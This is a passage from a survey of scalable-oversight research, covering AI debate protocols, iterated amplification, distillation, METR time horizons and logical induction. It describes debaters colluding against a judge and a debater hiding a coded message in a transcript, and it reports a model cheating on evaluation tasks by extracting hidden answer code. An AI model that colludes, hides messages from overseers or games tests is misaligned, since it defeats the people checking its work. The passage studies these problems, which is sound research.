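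In the most efficient version, the expert lists every question to the oracle with its answer and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so the expert can't change the list later. The expert then proves that the computation reaches the claimed result if the listed answers are right. Standard methods work for this proof because it doesn't involve the oracle. The judge then picks entries at random and asks the oracle those questions. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, 500 checks will miss all the wrong ones less than once in 150 attempts. The number of checks depends only on ε, not on the length of the list.

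This version is secure only against experts who can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against an expert with unlimited computing power. It needs more rounds and more oracle questions, particularly when the computation contains long chains of questions that depend on earlier answers.

The other condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The expert commits to one polynomial for the questions and another for the answers, and the judge compares them with the oracle at one random point. A single query is then enough, even if the computation isn't robust. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as an application, because any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. But the judge needs a trustworthy source for the values of the extended database, and the method doesn't help with ordinary human judgement.

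Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AI models with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need equal abilities, because the honest side can beat a much stronger opponent. The need for a truthful model is a more serious problem, because two models might both do better by cooperating against the judge. A method with one expert avoids that danger, but the expert must still carry out and record the whole computation.

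### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscation by making Alice write everything down, which gives up the main advantage of the original game. A programmer in such a debate would have to document in advance why every line of code works, instead of answering a reviewer's questions about one function. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* brings back the original game's step-by-step approach, in which Alice, the prover, splits claims into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each smaller claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw.

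The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the question into q sub-claims. She also says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A trusted random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each sub-claim as true or false. Together these imply an answer to the question that Alice split.
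5. Alice gains or loses points depending on how that answer compares with Bob's earlier probability. She then chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat the process with it.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Alice's score for a round is

weight × a × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability, the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Suppose that Bob gave a claim a 90% chance, Alice said that this was too high, and a person decides that the claim is false. Before weighting, she gains −1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.9 points. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

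Suppose Alice's main claim requires four sub-claims to be true, and she and Bob both know that exactly one is false but not which. In the original game, Bob would have to guess which one and would be wrong three times out of four. Here he gives each sub-claim a 75% chance and adds that exactly one is false, so his probability for the main claim is zero. If Alice picks a sub-claim and says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 points three times out of four and loses 0.75 points otherwise, which averages to zero. She can come out ahead on average only if she knows more than Bob about which sub-claim is false.

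The general proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell apart from the truth on average. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice if she makes few sub-claims, but the proof's bound on his work grows with 8 to the power q, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. That is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody can run, because it requires the true answers. It establishes that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it.

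#### Stability

Bob could abuse this protocol by doubting everything. If an honest argument has 100 steps that must all be right, he can give each a 99% chance of being right and say that exactly one is wrong. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but together they imply that the conclusion is false. The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be *stable*. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of error on each sub-claim is at most ε, the probability of error on the claim itself is at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ puts a tighter limit on how much small errors in the sub-claims can affect the claim.

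For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. Evidence from many sources can be much more stable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Removing this majority requires overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being overturned and the majority is certain to disappear. 100% is four times 25%, so ρ is 4.

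Safety doesn't depend on stability, because Bob can keep Alice's average score low whenever she gives a false answer, however unstable or obfuscated her argument is. Stability does affect usefulness. If an honest Alice has only an unstable argument, she may also score badly, and the protocol then rejects a true answer. This is deliberate, because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. An honest Alice needs only one stable way of splitting the question, but she must also know the answers to all the sub-claims it leads to. Many mathematical proofs would fail the stability test, so the paper suggests checking mathematical sub-claims by computer and reserving this kind of debate for less precise evidence.

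The weight given to each round increases by a factor of ρ, so that catching Bob late in the debate makes up for everything an honest Alice has lost before. With d rounds of splitting, she can expect a score of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

For ρ = 4 and d = 5 this is 1/4,096, which is a weak training signal. Noticing the difference between honesty and dishonesty would take on the order of 1,000 debates. That is still better than letting Bob choose sub-claims at random. With ten sub-claims per round, he would need about 100,000 debates to find one flaw. But the advantage depends on ρ being much smaller than q, and a large q makes the bound on Bob's work very large.

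The guarantee is about averages over many questions, so the judge can still reach the wrong verdict in some debates. If Alice settles on her best strategy against an estimator who responds as well as possible, she will answer nearly all questions correctly. Developers could tell from her average score whether training had worked. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the version of July 2026 corrects it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several things that debate needs before it could support a case that an AI system is safe, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough strategies.

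### A correct verdict with a hidden message

Even if the right side wins, the winning debater may have used the debate to influence the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Several sets of true evidence would be enough, and the debater picks the one that also hints that the owners neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also forms an impression of the owners that nobody asked for or checked.

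The paper analyses a mathematical version of this, using the doubly-efficient protocol for variable human judgements. The judge accepts Alice's probability at a disputed step if it is close enough to the judge's own estimate, so Alice has some freedom in what she reports. Suppose she knows the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question. She adds a small amount Δ to every probability if the answer is "yes" and subtracts it if "no". Each shift is too small for an honest Bob to challenge, but together they change how often the bits in the transcript are 1.

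If Δ is small enough, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.5 percentage points of the computation's own chance of answering "yes". But the transcript's information about the unrelated question grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the transcript contains a substantial share of the answer. For K = 1, the theorem allows shifts of just under 1/2,400, so reaching that point would take about six million steps, ignoring constant factors. The result assumes that no step is almost certain to go one way.

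The paper proposes letting Bob also object to a consistent bias over the last W rounds. Random errors partly cancel out when averaged, but a shift in the same direction doesn't, so Bob can detect shifts smaller by a factor of √W, or 100 when W = 10,000. But the judge then has to examine many rounds instead of one, and the remedy works only against this particular way of sending a message.

The theorem measures how much someone *could* learn from the transcript, so it doesn't show that a human judge would notice the pattern or be misled by it. A coded signal spread over millions of steps seems more useful for communicating with another AI system that reads the transcript. Selective but truthful evidence, as in the bridge example, is probably a greater danger for a human judge, and measuring the harm it does would take experiments.

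### Experiments with human and model judges

Experimenters have to know the right answer to tell whether a debate has helped, so they usually handicap the judge artificially. Often the judge can't read a text, which is a different problem from having the text but too little time to think about it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, the judges were people handicapped by limited knowledge and strong prior beliefs. They judged factual claims about topics such as Covid-19 after either hearing two AI models argue opposite sides or consulting a single AI adviser. They were more accurate after the debates, and the gain was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics.

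Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models to judge stronger ones and varied the judge's disadvantage. On some reading questions, the judge couldn't see the text. On questions about mathematics, programming and logic, it had the same information as the debaters but less ability. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. They were also more accurate with debate than alone when they lacked the text, but the results were mixed when they only lacked ability. The second case is closer to that of an agent that can't do the reasoning itself, so the mixed results are discouraging.

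*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest accuracy. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a long story, and the judges saw only the arguments and quotations from the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges, which is what supporters of debate hope will happen as models improve. But a short quotation often settles a question about a story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so long arguments with hidden flaws had little chance to develop.

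*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as both debaters and judges, again with a story that the judges couldn't read. The judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that ended with the wrong answer, the honest debater had made a mistake, which better debaters might avoid. In 52% of the consultancies that ended with the wrong answer, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, and a better adviser would presumably do that more often.

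*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, tested judges who could look at a passage but didn't have time to read it properly. Some also saw written arguments for a right and a wrong answer, each followed by a counter-argument. They did about as well with the arguments as without them. The exchanges were short and the judges couldn't ask questions, so this is weak evidence against longer debates, but it is one of the few direct tests of judges with too little time.

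Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the earliest of these experiments, mainly showed how dishonest debaters win. The judges did not know physics. Some debaters used vague words early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them, which Barnes and Christiano countered with cross-examination. They also found that rewarding the winner could encourage overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. In 98 cases out of 100, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who honestly says 98%. They therefore scored debaters by the probability each had given to what turned out to be true, with a heavy penalty for being confidently wrong. These changes dealt with the problems they were designed for but did not stop obfuscated arguments.

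## Training a fast model to imitate a slow process

A tree of copies or a debate has to run again for every new question. Distillation, which trains a fast model to give a slow process's answers directly, does most of the computation in advance. But developers have to run the slow process thousands of times to make the training data, so they can't use a year-long deliberation this way. Iterated amplification is meant to reach the results of long deliberation in stages, each of which uses only a short process.

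### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write Amplifyᴴ(X) for a person H who answers questions with the help of several copies of a model X. Training repeats four steps:

1. H receives a question, puts sub-questions to X, reads the replies and writes an answer.
2. The question and H's final answer become a training example.
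3. Developers train X on many such examples to give the final answer at once, with no sub-questions.
4. H starts again with the improved X as assistant.

Let X₀ be the untrained model and Xₙ the model after n rounds. If training worked perfectly, then

Xₙ₊₁ = Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ).

X₀ answers at random, so H ignores it, and X₁ learns the answers H would give alone. X₂ learns the answers H would give with help from copies of X₁, which are the answers a two-level tree would produce. After n rounds the model imitates an n-level tree, although each round only involves one person consulting copies of the previous model.

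If H asks ten sub-questions each time, a ten-level tree needs about 1.1 billion runs to answer one question. Ten rounds of amplification, each with 10,000 training questions, need 100,000 answers from H and a million replies from X. After that, each new question takes a single call to the model. (The 10,000 is illustrative, and a hard subject could need far more.) Most of the resources now go into H's labour and the computation for training.

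To reduce the labour, Christiano and colleagues train another model, H′, to predict which sub-question H would ask next and how H would combine the replies. H′ only has to learn one step of dividing a question, so it needs far fewer examples than a model that learns whole answers. They also run all the steps at the same time instead of in separate rounds, so X is always being trained to match answers slightly better than its own.

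The finished model may have learned a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole, which is useful because splitting a problem up is often inefficient. But the model doesn't contain the tree of sub-answers, so an overseer who doubts an answer can no longer look up the sub-answers behind it.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested the method on five small problems with exact answers. In one, the model is given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and must find where an item ends up after, say, 13 applications of the rule. This can be split into finding where the item is after six applications, finding where that result is after six more, and looking up the last step. Repeated splitting reduces any question about up to 63 applications to simple look-ups within five levels.

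A hand-written program replaced the person. It split the questions, combined the replies and could look up single facts, but it never gave the model the correct answer to a whole question.

| Task | What the model has to find | Questions the program helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many applications of a rule | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through earlier variables | 6,000 |
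| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all strings that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group of connected points that contains a given point | 20,000 |

The comparison models learned from the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question.

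To find the first step from x to y, the shortest-path program queried the model with that same question, got an alternative (half the time a random neighbour of x), and kept whichever of the two seemed closer to y. The model's answers therefore improved through comparison with alternatives, even though the question never got smaller. This process is closer to Christiano's equation for considered judgment than to a simple tree with a finite budget. It converged on good answers here because the program could check which points were neighbours.

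The experiments don't test the main assumption, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They used a program already written to divide the problems, so they provide no evidence about whether people can divide real ones. The training questions also covered every sub-question that would come up, which a designer would have to arrange deliberately for a realistic subject. Finally, the comparison models learned all five tasks from correct answers, which showed that a fast model could do them. Nobody knows in advance whether a fast model can answer a question about ethics or economic policy.

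Christiano and colleagues argue that dividing real tasks should still be feasible, because the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. For example, to help a person choose between two designs for a public transport system, copies of the model could estimate costs, look for risks and consider different groups of passengers. The person would then weigh up the results. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the new model still has something to learn from. The copies also don't have to work at the same time, so steps that must happen in order are less of an obstacle than for a human team in a hurry.

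That is a reasonable argument that the loop can start. It continues only if each round gains more from delegation than it loses in training. If delegation improves results by 10% but the new model falls 10% short of the group it imitates, the gain disappears and the loop stalls, perhaps far short of what a year's thought would have reached.

Developers still plan to use AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to first use AI to improve people's oversight, then train models on the improved oversight.

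### The same loop in board games

The loop has worked best in games, where the rules determine who won. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls it expert iteration and applies it to Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The slow "expert" was a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, simulating more for moves that had done well so far. The fast "apprentice" was a neural network that learned to choose a move without searching.

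After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so the two were about equally strong. Anthony and colleagues then let the network suggest moves for the search to examine. With the same number of simulations, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. The guided search took twice as long, but doubling the unguided search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%.

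AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced that October, repeated the loop on a much larger scale for the game of Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network that played at random. For each move in a game against itself, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network, which took about 0.4 seconds. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

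(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty for large parameters. Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). For each possible move a, pₐ is the probability the network gives it and πₐ the share the search gave it. The network thus learned to predict both what the search would play and who would win, and the better network made the next search stronger.

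A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues measured its strength in Elo points, a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
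| AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of search per move | 5,185 |

Without looking ahead, the network played almost as well as a program that had beaten a professional by searching on 176 graphics processors. But it was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the same network with five seconds to search, which means it would win about one game in 200,000. As the fast model learns to imitate the slow process, the slow process also improves because it uses the better model, so it stays ahead.

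When the search in AlphaGo Zero overrated some kind of move, the program lost games with it, and training on z, the result of each game, corrected the network. Iterated amplification has no equivalent of z. If a person in Amplifyᴴ(X) regularly gives too much weight to cost, X learns to do the same, and there is no final score to reveal the mistake.

### The price of replacing search with training

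Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it takes to replace search. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards of different sizes and varied how much they searched before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much computation during play. This held until the search was down to a single position.

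At that rate, replacing a search of 512 positions takes about 200 times as much training. The training happens once but saves computation on every move, so it is worthwhile for a program that will play enough games. Jones was surprised that the rate was so close to even, since he had expected a little computation during play to replace much more training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

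If the same rate held for the agent, fitting a year's thinking into fifteen minutes would take about 7,300 times as much training. Nobody has shown that it does. Jones studied one game with very simple rules, and the searches he compared differed by a factor of 512, whereas a year is 35,040 times as long as fifteen minutes. Difficulty also matters, since each extra row on the board multiplied the computation needed to learn perfect play by about seven.

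### Learning to answer without the written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is also a slow process that a faster one can imitate. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a small model, GPT-2 Small, to write out every step of a multiplication. They then removed the steps from the training examples a few at a time, starting with the earliest, and kept training the model until only the answer was left. The model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. When trained only on questions and answers, it couldn't multiply numbers with more than four digits. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with the same method solved just over half of a set of school word problems, though it did better when it could write out its reasoning.

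In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own answers, without supplying correct ones. They had it answer each question several times by a slower method, kept the answers that most attempts agreed on, and trained it to give those immediately. This worked for methods such as rephrasing the question first or removing irrelevant text from it, but failed for mathematical problems that needed a chain of thought.

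The multiplication result is less surprising given that a shallow circuit can do most of the steps of long multiplication in parallel. Writing out the steps helped with learning more than it was needed for computing the answer. The result therefore doesn't suggest that a model could learn to do a million squarings in one pass when each squaring depends on the previous one.

### How the imitation fails

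In the 2018 experiments, the model was always less accurate than the group it imitated, because it added its own mistakes to the group's. The group's answers at each level were slightly less accurate than the model's at the level below, because the group needed several correct sub-answers to get one answer right.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose every answer depends on two sub-answers, and the model gets 1% of questions wrong even when both sub-answers are right. A tree with n levels contains N = 2ⁿ − 1 questions, and if any mistake spoils the result, the model's final answer is right with probability

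0.99ᴺ.

That is 73% after five rounds and about one in 29,000 after ten. A real tree whose copies erred just as often would do no better, so distillation doesn't cause the problem. Checks can catch some mistakes, as when the shortest-path program rejected any "first step" that wasn't next to the starting point, and training can average out random ones. As with voting, neither helps when every copy makes the same mistake, and the next model will learn that mistake as if it were correct.

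Some answers require a long chain of dependent steps that a network with too few layers can't perform, however it is trained. The model will instead learn to make its best guess, which may look just as confident as a computed answer. Hubinger's result that amplification reaches EXP doesn't account for this limit, because it assumes an optimal model. When a network falls short, it can be hard to tell whether it is too small or has had too little training. Anthony and colleagues mention earlier work on Atari games in which a network stayed well below the search it imitated, even after training on 800,000 examples. Their own network caught up in Hex, but that was a different game with a better training method. The obvious remedy is to let the model think for a while before answering, but this gives up some of the time saved.

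A fast model may also succeed only on familiar questions. A network that copies an expert's moves will sometimes err and reach a position that the expert never would, and that its training did not cover. Anthony and colleagues addressed this by collecting 300,000 positions that the network reached in its own play and using the search to choose a move in each. Training on these extra examples made the network 120 Elo points stronger. For a model that advises people, the equivalent would be to run the slow process again on the unfamiliar questions that arise in use, which requires someone to recognize them as unfamiliar.

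Measuring how closely a model imitates its teacher doesn't reveal these failures. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the move a search chose and another to predict the share of the search spent on each move. Both mispredicted the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger because, when it was wrong, it tended to pick a move of similar value. Silver and colleagues found that a network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did but played much worse.

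### How much human working time one run replaces

Board games have Elo ratings, but other work needs a different scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed using human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. It also reflects everything the model does during a run, including writing out its reasoning and using tools, so it measures much more than distillation.

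To estimate a horizon, METR times experts on a set of tasks and runs each model on every task around eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Suppose h is 40 hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on tasks that take a person ten hours, and a 99% chance only on those that take about 24 minutes. Someone who needs to rely on each result would care more about the 24 minutes than the 40 hours.

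In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person about that long. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in a news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, but that no model reached the required standard on work that depends heavily on judgement.

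Very little of this comes from a single pass through the network. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, answering without written reasoning, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about three and a half minutes. The figure is rough because the model itself estimated the human times, but it suggests that for now most of an agent's time horizon comes from thinking and acting during the run.

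Time horizons depend on which tasks METR uses. All the tasks in its original set involved software engineering or research, and the longest took people 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). When METR (2026) changed the set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Cheating has since become a bigger problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. It detected these attempts more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

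A task also needs a result that a program can score, and much real work has none. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons therefore greatly overstate how well agents do ordinary research. His evidence includes OpenAI figures summarized in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. With a horizon of 40 hours and β equal to 1, the formula predicts a success rate of over 90% on a four-hour task.

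Naam is probably right that a week on METR's tasks doesn't mean a week of ordinary work. The OpenAI figures are also an imperfect measure, because staff choose what to delegate and may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Success varied too much by kind of work for one number to describe it, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that runs and serves finished models.

### Research that the original authors rejected

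Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no automatic score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, and asked an author of each paper to review the result like a conference submission. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own reasoning and a separate budget for experiments.

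The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas resembled those the human researchers had started with. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up too early and then wrote papers about negative results. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

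The original researchers had spent months on their papers, so a time horizon of hours or even a week gave no reason to expect the agents to succeed. But lack of time doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Both agents finished with more than half of their reasoning budget unspent, and neither started again with a new approach after its first day. A rerun of the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software used up the $3,000 budget in just over two days but produced much the same kind of paper.

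This is a small study. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that some of them were known sceptics of the idea that AI will soon automate its own development. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the agents were weak at choosing what to try and recognising when a result was good enough, and a person in Amplifyᴴ(X) is supposed to make those decisions.

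The agents could have learned from AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded to the criticism by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could provide a training signal for research, as the outcome of each game did for AlphaGo Zero. But both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

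## Predicting a conclusion before the reasoning is finished

An agent that guesses 8,051 is composite before trying any divisors is predicting the result of a calculation it hasn't done. Trained neural networks routinely make such predictions, but with no guarantee about which will be right. Theorists have therefore asked what counts as a good prediction for a reasoner with limited computation, and they have found algorithms that provably make good predictions in the long run.

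### Logical uncertainty

Someone can know exactly which program a computer runs and still not know what its output will be. They may not know the input, because it depends on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, for example because it calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The person could resolve the second kind, called *logical uncertainty*, just by thinking for longer, but no amount of thinking would reveal how the coin landed.

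Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about whether the digit is even. It requires that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, every statement implies every true mathematical statement. So if the digit is even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, and anyone who follows the rule must be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2.

The traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a person whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the answer to a mathematical question can also take money from someone who hasn't, so a person could avoid all such losses only by knowing every logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but limit the bookmaker's computing power.

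### Probabilities as prices

In the model, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 every day for each sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow prover publishes more theorems each day. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices so far. A trader may run for longer each day, but its running time on day n can grow only as a polynomial in n.

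A trader may hold shares in sentences that the prover hasn't proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every possible "world", meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds still possible on those days, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

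Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader has paid $5 for shares worth $10, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader never risked more than $5, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the prices for its output on some input are:

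| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| The output is 0 | 40 cents |
| The output is 1 | 35 cents |
| The output is 2 | 35 cents |

A trader who sells one share of each of the three sentences receives $1.10 and will owe exactly $1, a profit of 10 cents. But until the prover has ruled out all three sentences being true, the trader might owe $3 and lose $1.90. To limit its risk, the trader has to wait for such trades to settle before making many more.

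Some sentences are never proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proof would estimate whether a sentence is provable rather than whether it is true. Valuing shares in every world consistent with what has been proved so far avoids this problem. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences that the prover can never prove individually, although it can prove that at least one is true. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents each and ten of the other at 30 cents each pays $5. Once the prover shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

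### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can calculate such prices. On day n, their algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. It runs each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. It combines the results into one large trader, in which trader number k with budget b has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
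4. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

For example, suppose that two traders are interested in the sentence "this program eventually stops". At a price of x dollars, the first wants to buy 0.7 − x shares and the second 0.4 − x, where a negative number means selling. Over all its budgets, the first has a total weight of 1/2 and the second 1/4. Their orders cancel out when

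½(0.7 − x) + ¼(0.4 − x) = 0,

which gives a price of 60 cents. After weighting, the first trader buys 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.05. 

If the prover later shows that the program stops, the shares that the first trader bought for 3 cents become worth 5 cents, so the first trader gains 2 cents and the second loses 2 cents. A trader that keeps losing uses up its budgets and stops affecting prices.

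No efficient trader can exploit these prices. If one could gain without limit, the large trader would too, because it contains a fixed fraction of that trader and the others can lose at most $2 in total. But the large trader's possible gains add up to less than $1 over all time.

The prices depend on the trades, which depend on the prices. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, there would be no consistent price for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices. Brouwer's theorem, which also solves Christiano's equation J = Rᴶ, then guarantees that suitable prices exist. For sentences like this one, the price approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

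### Learning patterns before the prover reaches them

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. If Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth theorem on day n, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

Suppose φₙ is the statement that a certain slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Every φₙ is true, but no general proof exists, so the prover has to run the program on each input. This might take one day for φ₁, ten for φ₂ and 100 for φ₃. At that rate, proving φ₂₀ takes 10¹⁹ days, but a logical inductor that has learned the pattern assigns φ₂₀ a high probability by day 20.

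*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition. If an efficient method can detect a pattern that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use it to make money. Here a trader could buy a share whenever the price fell below 90 cents, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 10 cents and repeat. If the price kept falling below 90 cents forever, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

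Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. After enough claims turn out to be right, Hardy can reasonably believe later ones that he is far from able to prove.

A logical inductor learns how often answers are true when individual answers look random. An efficient trader can calculate the nth digit of π by day n, so Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61 and the fourth is too large to write out. If nobody can efficiently predict these digits, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. At 8 cents, a trader could buy 100 shares for $8 and expect about ten to pay $1 each.

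### Trust in later beliefs

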